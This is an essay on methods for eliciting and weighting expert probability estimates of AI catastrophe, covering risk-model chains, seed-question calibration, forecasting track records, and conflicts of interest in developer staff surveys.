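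Jackson and other researchers have proposed a different structure, which the workshop paper compares with SaferAI's. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks for its scenarios, but simple ones that follow a single attack. The proposed network covers the wider system, including defences, and estimates the probability that a threat crosses a limit that matters to a regulator. It handles links between factors much better, but it can need many probabilities, most of which experts would have to supply. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form loops, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

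### Would it be better just to ask?

A much simpler option is to give cybersecurity experts a detailed description of a new AI model and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. They could use everything they know about the model, rather than just its scores on two benchmarks, and they could allow for reactions that SaferAI's multiplication leaves out. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of an attack. SaferAI's method would double the estimated damage. But if the higher profits attract twice as many criminals, the damage quadruples, and if companies then spend enough on security to halve the success rate, it falls back to double. An expert can roughly account for all of this. If such reactions matter more than the details of each stage, a careful risk model that omits them could easily be less accurate than an informed guess.

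In SaferAI's experience, experts find narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on them more readily. Someone who prefers direct questions might object that this agreement could hide most of the uncertainty. If experts agree about every stage of an attack but still disagree about the overall risk, they must disagree about how the stages fit together, which the organisers decided for them.

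The better argument for the chain is that it lets other people check the answer. If two experts give $10 million and $1 billion, a chain can show that they agree on everything except the number of attackers, which police data might help to settle. It also shows which stage of an attack is hardest, and so where a new defence or test would help most. Direct answers don't show this, and the experts giving them may have different scenarios in mind. Some older research found that people estimate more accurately when they break a question down, but it isn't clear that this carries over to AI, or that the gain remains after so many estimates are multiplied together.

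Guidance could recommend asking each expert for the total first, then for the parts, and then showing the expert what total the parts imply. If someone gives a total of 1% and parts that multiply to 0.01%, either one of the two is wrong or the chain is missing something, and the expert is well placed to say which. The SSHAC committee recommended much the same check on experts' earthquake rates. The extra question would take minutes, compared with eight weeks of work on the parts.

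### Belief and plausibility

Some people think a probability is the wrong thing to ask for, however the organisers arrive at it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He illustrates this by asking how likely you are to roll a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three.

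Of the three sides of the die you have seen, one has a star and two don't. The probability of a star could therefore be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, though you might estimate 1/3 from the sides you have seen. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for something. He calls the 4/6 Plausibility, which is what remains after you subtract the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. If you saw the other sides, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

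For a catastrophe, Lohn would have each expert divide 100% between certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C / (C + N). An expert who gives a 25% probability might therefore mean C = 25%, N = 75% and I = 0%, or C = 0.1%, N = 0.3% and I = 99.6%. In the first case the expert knows a lot and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while in the second the expert has almost no basis for an estimate. A minister might pay for safeguards in the first case and for research in the second.

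Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, whose first median estimates were 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could mathematically have had the same Belief, 0.05%, and disagreed only about the evidence *against* a catastrophe and about how much they didn't know. Nobody can tell whether they did, because the organisers asked only for probabilities.

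The weak point is the step from evidence to a probability. Lohn's formula assumes that the hidden sides of the die resemble the visible ones. Someone who instead gave each hidden side an even chance of a star would get 5/12, or 42%, from the same observations. For the expert with 99.6% ignorance, assuming even chances raises the probability from 25% to 50%, because when ignorance is this large, the result depends almost entirely on the rule for handling ignorance.

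Combining experts makes this worse. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, 3% of the combined evidence (0.15 × 0.2) points to a catastrophe, 68% (0.85 × 0.8) points to no catastrophe, and the remaining 29% is conflict. One standard rule, Dempster's, discards the conflict and gives a Belief of 3/71, or 4.2%. Another, Yager's, counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Both rules are for experts with independent evidence, but AI experts have often read the same papers, so Lohn suggests a third method for them that behaves more like an average.

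The choice of rule matters at least as much for Belief and Plausibility as it does for ordinary probabilities, which Lohn counts as an important shortcoming. These answers are also harder to test. Organisers can check the calibration of an expert's probabilities, but they have no equally simple check on a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, since almost any outcome would be compatible with them.

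Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. Adding these two questions would take almost no effort, and guidance could reasonably include them, provided that organisers publish the answers as they are and don't rely on a combined figure.

### What a disaster would cost

Organisers could also ask experts to assume the disaster happens and estimate how much it would cost. For years, the US government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

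This has some attractions, because insurers are used to risking money on rare events and know what they have insured and where, which few AI researchers know. If every insurer has to price the same scenario, such as a week-long AI-enabled attack on the power grid, the government can also add up their estimates and see whether the industry could pay.

The exercise would mostly supply the last of SaferAI's four factors, the damage per successful attack. The estimated loss could be $50 billion whether the attack has a 1% or a 0.001% chance of happening. An actual premium would reflect both the damage and the probability, but an insurer that names a price in an exercise doesn't have to sell at it, so it has less reason to get the probability right. The method also stops working for the worst cases, such as human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim on the policy.

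### Can a decision do without a probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Their argument has considerable merit. We trust a probability when it comes from a record of similar events, a well-tested theory, or a forecaster who has done well on similar questions. Insurers have such a record for house fires, and physicists have such a theory for radioactive decay. For an AI catastrophe, we have no such record or theory, and no forecaster has a track record on similar questions.

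The economist and journalist Tim Harford makes a related complaint in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). The usual way to hold forecasters accountable is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but he observes that this is not a satisfactory way to test forecasts of human extinction. He also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops, so even with a perfect forecast it would have made the wrong machines.

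Much of Harford's criticism concerns numbers that people swap in public to get attention or start a conversation. An elicitation that records the scenarios and reasons behind each number would avoid some of this criticism and might have prompted the mainframe company to ask about laptops, but it wouldn't provide the missing track record.

The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose a regulator could delay a model for further safety work at a cost of $2 billion, and the work would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster without the delay is *p*, the delay prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × *p* × $1 trillion, which is more than $2 billion whenever *p* is above 0.4%. A regulator who refuses the delay because it costs more than it is expected to save is acting as if *p* were below 0.4%, even if no one has written a number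 down. Leaving that assumption unstated makes it harder for other people to see and challenge.

The reply is right in this form, but the decision implies only that *p* is on one side of 0.4%, not that it is a specific value such as 0.1% or 0.37%. The regulator may also care about things other than expected cost, such as avoiding any risk of something irreversible, in which case the decision doesn't imply even that.

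This suggests that experts often don't need to be nearly as precise as critics fear. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessors should place new and rare risks in broad bands, such as one for each power of ten, instead of giving exact probabilities. The three experts the regulator phoned gave 0.1%, 2% and 20%. If the break-even point is 0.4%, two of them favour the delay and one opposes it, and none would change sides if their estimate were wrong by a factor of three. The choice of average doesn't matter here either, since the geometric mean of 1.6% and the ordinary mean of 7.4% are both well above 0.4%. If the delay cost $20 billion, the break-even point would be 4%, between the two averages, and the regulator would need a more precise answer than a band.

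Guidance could therefore have the regulator work out the break-even point before the elicitation starts, so that everyone knows how precise the answers need to be. It should probably also have the regulator withhold the figure from the experts until they have answered. An expert who wants the model released and knows that the break-even point is 0.4% could deliberately give a lower estimate.

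## Seed questions when the catastrophe has never happened

When two groups of experts disagree by a factor of a hundred, an organiser would like to know which to believe. In other fields, organisers can get some idea from seed questions. The best-known way to weight experts by their results is Cooke's method, also called the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988. It has a decent record on ice sheets, volcanoes and invasive fish, among other subjects. It can help with AI catastrophe only if experts who do well on seed questions, which have known answers, also do well at estimating the risk of something that has never happened.

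### How the classical model scores an expert

Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for *N* seed questions. The quantiles cut the possible answers to each question into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should in the long run fall into these intervals in the shares 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Call these expected shares *p* and the shares that the organiser actually finds *s*. The mismatch between them is the relative information:

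I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The result is zero when the shares match perfectly, and it grows as they move apart.

If the expert really is calibrated and the questions are independent of each other, 2*N* × I roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. The organiser uses this curve to find the p-value, which is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. That p-value is the expert's calibration score. With ten seed questions, it works out like this:

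| True answers in each interval | Inside the 90% range | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 2 of 10 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

In the second row, for example, the two middle shares are both 0.5, so I = 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.105. Multiplying by 20 gives 2.1, and a calibrated expert would get a value at least that high 55% of the time.

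The top row is the best score anyone can get with ten questions. It is higher than the score for getting all ten within range, because a 90% range is supposed to miss occasionally. But small differences in these scores mean very little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts who give identical ranges for ten questions and differ only in four of their medians. The expert whose four medians are exactly right scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because of how the method counts an answer that falls on a boundary. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with so few questions. Hanea and Nane would treat any score above 0.05 as good, and they want at least 15 seeds for a typical study, up from the original advice of eight to ten.

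An expert can be well calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also scores informativeness. This measures how much an expert concentrates probability compared with spreading it evenly over the whole range of the panel's answers (plus 10% at each end). The score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the fraction of that whole range in interval *i*. Suppose the question is how many months a capability will take to arrive, and the whole range is 0 to 100. A bold expert who gives quantiles of 20, 30 and 40 months scores 1.16, while a cautious one who gives 10, 40 and 80 scores 0.13.

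An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their average informativeness across the seed questions. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score. The final answer is the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

Suppose the bold and cautious experts are typically that bold and that cautious. If the true answers fall 4, 1, 1, 4 across the bold expert's four intervals and 0, 5, 5, 0 across the cautious expert's, the cautious expert gets roughly 12,000 times as much weight. But if the bold expert's split is 2, 3, 3, 2 instead, the bold expert's weight is about 0.12 and the cautious expert's is about 0.07. The bold expert then gets more than 60% of the total weight, despite missing four times out of ten with ranges that should miss once. So the model gives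 very little weight to experts with terrible calibration, but among passable experts it favours those with narrow ranges.

### Do the weights beat a plain average?

Most experts are badly calibrated, so there is room for improvement. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, report that only 133 of 516 experts in studies since 2006 had a calibration score above 0.05. Most studies had at least one or two experts above that threshold, and the best and worst scores in a single study usually differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

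*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better in 32, but the analysts had scored the weights on the same seed questions they used to set them. A fairer test sets the weights with 80% of the seeds, scores them on the other 20%, and repeats this for every possible split. On that test, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues added 16 more studies, the total rose to 42 of 49, far more than chance would explain.

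On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54. They still won overall because they were much more informative, with narrower ranges. That trade might suit someone planning a hospital budget, but a regulator who mostly fears being surprised by a catastrophe might prefer the wider ranges.

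Other researchers have found less support for performance weights. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem of testing weights on fresh questions, removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and checked how well they predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they later looked at 40.

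Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the 80% expert by four to one, so the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. The same happens when a head is removed. Over all ten tosses, this makes the weighted forecast look about a hundred times worse than it is.

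This seems right, but it only explains why Clemen's test could miss a real advantage and doesn't show that there is one. It would be better if more of the favourable evidence came from people other than the model's inventor, though some does. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies and also found that performance weights did significantly better.

Cooke and colleagues also tested, without using any weights, whether differences between experts are just luck. If they were, shuffling the answers among the members of a panel would produce imaginary experts who differ about as much as the real ones. They shuffled the answers 1,000 times for each study. By luck alone, the real panel's average calibration should land in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore better than others, at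 least on questions from one field that they answer in one sitting.

All these tests use performance on some seed questions to predict performance on other seed questions. Analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, which is why they need experts.

### Ten quiet years

Even a decade without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence about which expert's risk estimate is right. Suppose one expert says there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another says 10%. The chance of ten years passing without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, under the first estimate and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, under the second. Ten such years would therefore favour the first expert by a factor of only 2.6. Someone who began by thinking the two equally credible should still give the second expert more than a one-in-four chance of being right.

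It would take 31 quiet years to favour the 1% expert by twenty to one. Smaller probabilities are even harder to separate. Ten quiet years favour an expert who says 0.1% a year over one who says 1% by a factor of less than 1.1. The catastrophe itself would be strong evidence for the pessimist, but it would come too late for the regulator to use in weighting the panel.

A regulator could try using other rare events as seeds, but even a hundred of them might not reveal a large error. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 different events a 1% chance, when such events really happen 3% of the time. About one time in five, at most one of the hundred will happen, and the expert will seem well calibrated despite being wrong by a factor of three.

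Cooke's scores also apply to continuous quantities, such as dates or dollars, whereas "will there be a catastrophe?" is a yes-or-no question. Cooke proposed a version for such questions, but Hanea and Nane say that analysts have hardly used it, that it needs many more seeds, and that a study shouldn't mix the two types of question. They see no reason to think that skill at one type of task carries over to another. In a couple of studies, experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities were, if anything, worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

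The seed-question model is therefore better suited to estimating the parts of a risk model, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than the chance of disaster itself. Murray and colleagues took a simple average of their experts' estimates in the malware pilot, and could have tried seed questions there.

### What could stand in for it

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that are on the same subject as the real question and about the future, so that nobody can remember the answer. They treat questions about the past from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. The available AI questions are mostly from a neighbouring subject, but they are about the future.

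Benchmark scores are the easiest seed questions to use. They are continuous, new ones appear constantly, and an organiser can have answers within months. Their great weakness is that they move together, while the chi-square test assumes independent questions. A single jump in AI capabilities can raise every score at once. If an expert underestimates the overall pace of progress, five of ten true scores might fall above the expert's 95% quantile, with 0, 2 and 3 in the three lower intervals. The calibration score would then be about 0.0006, which is very poor, though the expert may have made only one mistake that the test counted five times.

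Questions about release dates have a similar problem, and they partly test knowledge of companies' marketing plans. Incident counts are closer to what the regulator cares about, but they depend on who reports what. Cybercrime losses are more promising because the FBI publishes a figure every year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP surveys, the median expert expected losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. Nobody can properly score either forecast until 2030, because each depends on how fast AI progresses until then. An organiser who wants a seed question should ask for an unconditional forecast of the 2026 figure.

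Government action is another candidate, but questions about it can be fiddly to score, as LEAP shows. The panel estimated when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models were already out, so a forecaster who had expected the suspension would have received no credit for it.

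The closest substitute may be an experiment on the danger itself, such as a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Such a trial is expensive and answers only a few questions, but those questions bear directly on one step towards a catastrophe.

### How forecasters have done on AI so far

The 2022 tournament on existential risk included many short-range questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

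| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect a single surprise about how fast language models would improve, the ratio is nearer to 2.5 to 1. The true ratio is probably closer to the second figure.

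The experts' lead on AI didn't make them more accurate overall, because most of the 38 questions weren't about AI benchmarks. Neither group was simply timid about new technology, since both expected far too much of green technology. For example, superforecasters predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

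Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend continues. Seed questions like these could give the most weight to whoever extrapolates most faithfully. That habit is useful for forecasting benchmarks but less obviously so for forecasting a catastrophe, which would break sharply from every year so far.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, produced the most striking miss. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that humans cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix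 failed laboratory experiments.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, before the institute published the study. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary by the test's makers, reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

Taken literally, the median expert's answers imply that the risk was already 1.5%, five times the headline figure of 0.3%. But the experts might reasonably have replied that a test AI passes so early must be a weaker indicator of danger than they had assumed, and lowered the 1.5% instead of abandoning the 0.3%.

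A later experiment gave some support to that reply. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Half of the comparison was between people with the internet alone, 6.6% of whom finished all three, and people who also had the language models of summer 2025, 5.2% of whom did. The difference was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict these numbers:

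| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone's median | 12% | 27% |

This time people overestimated AI. The superforecasters, whose benchmark forecasts had been the least accurate in the tournament, came closest, and the virologists were furthest off. The samples are small, so this ranking is only fairly likely to be right. Current models are much stronger than those in the trial, but the forecasts were about the models of the time, so they were still wrong.

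In these results, forecasters seem to underestimate how fast AI will pass tests and overestimate how quickly this will matter in the world. A survey of predictions for 2025 only partly fits this pattern. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It was too high on how much the public would care. The sample was unusual. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 participants as fairly junior people who expected powerful AI soon and thought the risk of catastrophe was high.

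Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that their own scenario had overestimated the pace by more, with measurable progress running at about 65% of the speed they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

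### Does the skill carry over?

Anyone who wants to weight a panel on AI catastrophe by its answers to short-range questions needs three things to be true:

1. Some people are consistently better than others at short-range questions about AI.
2. An organiser can identify them with the number of seeds a panel will tolerate.
3. Whatever makes them better also makes them better at judging rare harms decades away.

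The first claim is probably true. Cooke's shuffled panels are evidence for it, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced LEAP, cites research in which superforecasters stayed more accurate than others through several years of geopolitical questions. But the difference may be small among good forecasters. In the tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while the public was 1.82 standard deviations behind the median participant. Seed questions would easily have distinguished the public from the participants, but it would have been hard to rank the participants with them.

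The second claim is weaker, because the organiser's choice of seeds can determine which group scores best. Benchmark questions from the tournament would have favoured the domain experts over the superforecasters, whereas questions about the laboratory trial would have favoured the superforecasters over the virologists. An organiser with a preferred answer could choose seeds to suit it, and an honest one might do so by accident. Using several kinds of seeds helps, as does choosing them before anyone knows how the panel will answer.

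The main disagreement is over the third claim. One argument for it is that overconfidence seems to be a general habit. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth half the time on benchmarks, revenue and cybercrime will probably be overconfident about extinction too. Another is that long-range risk depends partly on capabilities. A panel that thinks AI is five years away from a dangerous skill it already has will misjudge the risk for the next five years, however well its members understand terrorists.

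But capability estimates are often the smaller source of error. The expert from earlier got a 1.2% risk by multiplying a 60% chance that AI gains a dangerous biological skill by a 2% chance of mass murder if it does. If the expert knew for certain that AI would gain the skill, the total would rise only to 2%. The estimated chance of mass murder could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. It depends on attackers, safeguards and governments, and benchmark seeds don't test experts' judgment of those.

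There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting technical progress in AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its political and cultural effects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed a well-regarded set of predictions about AI and found that most of the technical ones came true, while most of the political and cultural ones didn't. He thinks, plausibly, that politics and economics will increasingly decide how AI turns out, so a reputation for predicting capabilities is becoming a worse guide to who will forecast well.

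In the tournament, which provides the most direct test, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of any long-range risk. Likewise, in the survey on 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

A correlation near zero shows that accurate participants didn't tend to give higher or lower long-range figures than everyone else. It doesn't show that they are no better at long-range questions, because nobody knows the right answers to those. Perhaps the typical participant was already about right. The test may also have been too weak to detect a relationship, since the participants differed so little in accuracy. Whatever the explanation, weighting the tournament's forecasts by short-range accuracy would have done little to settle the argument about extinction.

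The laboratory study allows the same check on forecasts of a nearer and smaller disaster. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 of their 77 forecasters who did best on 12 questions about the trial, which was in effect a rough seed exercise. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. Before they knew the trial's results, the 15 gave a median estimate of 0.18% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the full group.

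The accurate forecasters still disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70, compared with a factor of 200 in the full group. Picking the best performers narrowed the range but left it far too wide to guide a regulator's decisions. It's hard to see why seed questions would work better for catastrophes decades away, where their link to the real question is even weaker.

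A better test will be possible in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The results will show whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight, but not whether it predicts accuracy over eighty.

### Using seeds only to exclude people

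A more modest use of seed questions is to drop the badly calibrated experts and weight the rest equally. This needs a much weaker version of the third claim: the organiser only has to believe that someone who scores five in a million, on questions of several kinds, probably can't express beliefs as numbers very well. There is little reason to believe that an expert who scores 0.55 knows more about extinction than one who scores 0.10, and this approach doesn't assume it.

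The cutoff has to be low. At the usual level of 0.05, about three quarters of the experts in Cooke's studies would fail, so a panel of eight would shrink to two. The seed questions should also be of more than one kind, so that an expert isn't excluded for misjudging a single jump in benchmark scores. With ten seed questions, a cutoff of 0.001 would keep an expert even if three of the true answers fell below the expert's ranges, two in the lower part, two in the upper part and three above. This is generous, since six of the ten ranges missed the true answer.

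Even then, excluding people for poor estimates may remove those with the best information. The virologists who badly overestimated the novices still know far more than the superforecasters about what can go wrong in a laboratory. A virologist who fails the seed questions could stay on without supplying a probability, as what the earthquake specialists call a resource expert.

Guidance could ask organisers to choose the seed questions and the cutoff in advance, publish every expert's score, and report the result with and without the excluded experts. If the two results are as close as 0.3% and 0.18%, the exclusions will affect few decisions. If they differ by a factor of ten, the regulator should ask to see the excluded experts' reasoning before relying on either.

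## Experts with a stake in the answer

Seed questions can show that an expert is bad at giving probabilities, but not that an expert will be honest when they have a stake in the answer. Someone who works for an AI developer has nothing to gain from misjudging next year's cybercrime losses, but may have a lot to gain from a low estimate of the risk from their employer's next model. A good calibration score would make that estimate more persuasive.

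### What counts as a conflict of interest

An expert has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose from the answer they give, whether or not it is true. Suppose one of the three experts the regulator phoned, the one who said 0.1%, works for the developer and owns shares in it. That expert has a conflict, but 0.1% may still be their honest view, and it may be right.

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, and people can be biased without any stake, for example by anchoring on the first number they see. Advocacy means openly arguing for a conclusion, which many people do without pay. Selection by belief happens when people join or leave a group because of what they already think. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and those who come to see the work as indefensible are more likely to quit. A company's staff could therefore have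 unusual views about risk even if none of them owned shares in it.

Outsiders have interests too. The expert who said 20% might run a charity that raises money by warning about AI, and the one who said 2% might have published that figure and be embarrassed to change it. METR discloses on its website that companies it assesses have given it access to their models and free use of them, which a company could presumably withdraw after a harsh review.

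The people who built an unreleased model have the best evidence about it, because they have used it every day for weeks and seen where it fails. Most outsiders get comparable experience only after the company releases it, so the regulator can't simply look for experts with no stake.

### What a small stake does to an honest forecaster

Suppose organisers score experts by the squared-error rule. The penalty is the square of the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so experts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

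Now suppose the expert also bears an outside cost of *c* times the probability they report, perhaps because a high figure would hurt their employer. They do best to minimise:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² + *cq*

The slope of this expression is 2(*q* − *p*) + *c*, which is zero when *q* = *p* − *c*/2. With *c* = 0.1, an expert who believes 10% reports 5%. Reporting 5% instead of 10% adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected penalty but reduces the outside cost by 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. Anyone with the same stake who believes 5% or less reports zero. An expert who benefits from alarming figures has a negative *c*. With *c* = −0.1, an expert who believes 10% reports 15%.

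It doesn't take much money to do this. If the organisers charge experts $1,000 times the squared error, a *c* of 0.1 equals $1 per percentage point. An employee with $1 million in shares who thinks each extra percentage point in the estimate would reduce their value by 0.02% stands to lose $200 a point, and so does best financially by reporting zero. To keep the distortion down to one percentage point, the organisers would have to raise the multiplier from $1,000 to $1 million.

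Real experts are less calculating than this, and most would hate to give a number they didn't believe. But someone who finds anything from 3% to 15% defensible can settle on 5% without feeling dishonest. Averaging doesn't correct this if everyone has the same stake, since ten employees who each report 5% instead of 10% will still average 5%.

Scoring works even less well when a question may never resolve. If there is an even chance that anyone will score the answer, the expected penalty halves and the best report becomes *p* − *c*, which is zero in the first example. If nobody will score it, even a slight outside interest in a low answer makes zero the best report. A forecast of human extinction could be scored only if extinction did not happen, so an expert who cared only about their score would report zero even with no outside interest.

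### Asking the staff

The best-documented insider elicitations are Anthropic's surveys of its own employees. Anthropic already had a section on one in its system card for the Claude 4 models of May 2025. (A system card is the document on testing and risk that a developer publishes with a model.)

The most important survey was about Claude Opus 4.6. In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had passed the company's capability threshold for automating AI research. Recent models had reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on answers from 16 employees. METR, which saw the questions, regarded one as crucial: whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

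The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 49% would have chosen the same option as someone who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 respondents had put it at 40%, Anthropic could have reported unanimous agreement that the model fell short, even though a 40% chance of crossing the threshold within three months would have been alarming.

Five of the 16 participants gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR considered the sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to revise it.

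Clearing up misunderstandings is good practice, but Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk. Suppose four of the 16 respondents had misread the question, two answering too high and two too low. Following up only the high answers would correct two mistakes and leave the two that made the model look less capable. People may also find it harder to give an alarming answer to a colleague than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

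The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Employees were told at the start that Anthropic would use the survey as a main input in ruling the higher safety level in or out. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied mostly on its own tests and on the absence, after months of public use, of any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The survey's conclusion was therefore probably right, but Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if every employee had put the chance at 30%. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting employees give any percentage, surveying more of them, recording how long each had used the model, and making the wording neutral. These changes would take almost no effort,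 and guidance could require all of them.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

One reason for caution is that working faster does not always produce more value. METR (2026) tried to separate the two in its own survey. A researcher who uses AI to make ten charts in an hour, when each would once have taken an hour, is working ten times as fast. But if only one of the charts was worth making, the hour has produced about as much value as before. Anthropic's poll partly avoided this problem by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway.

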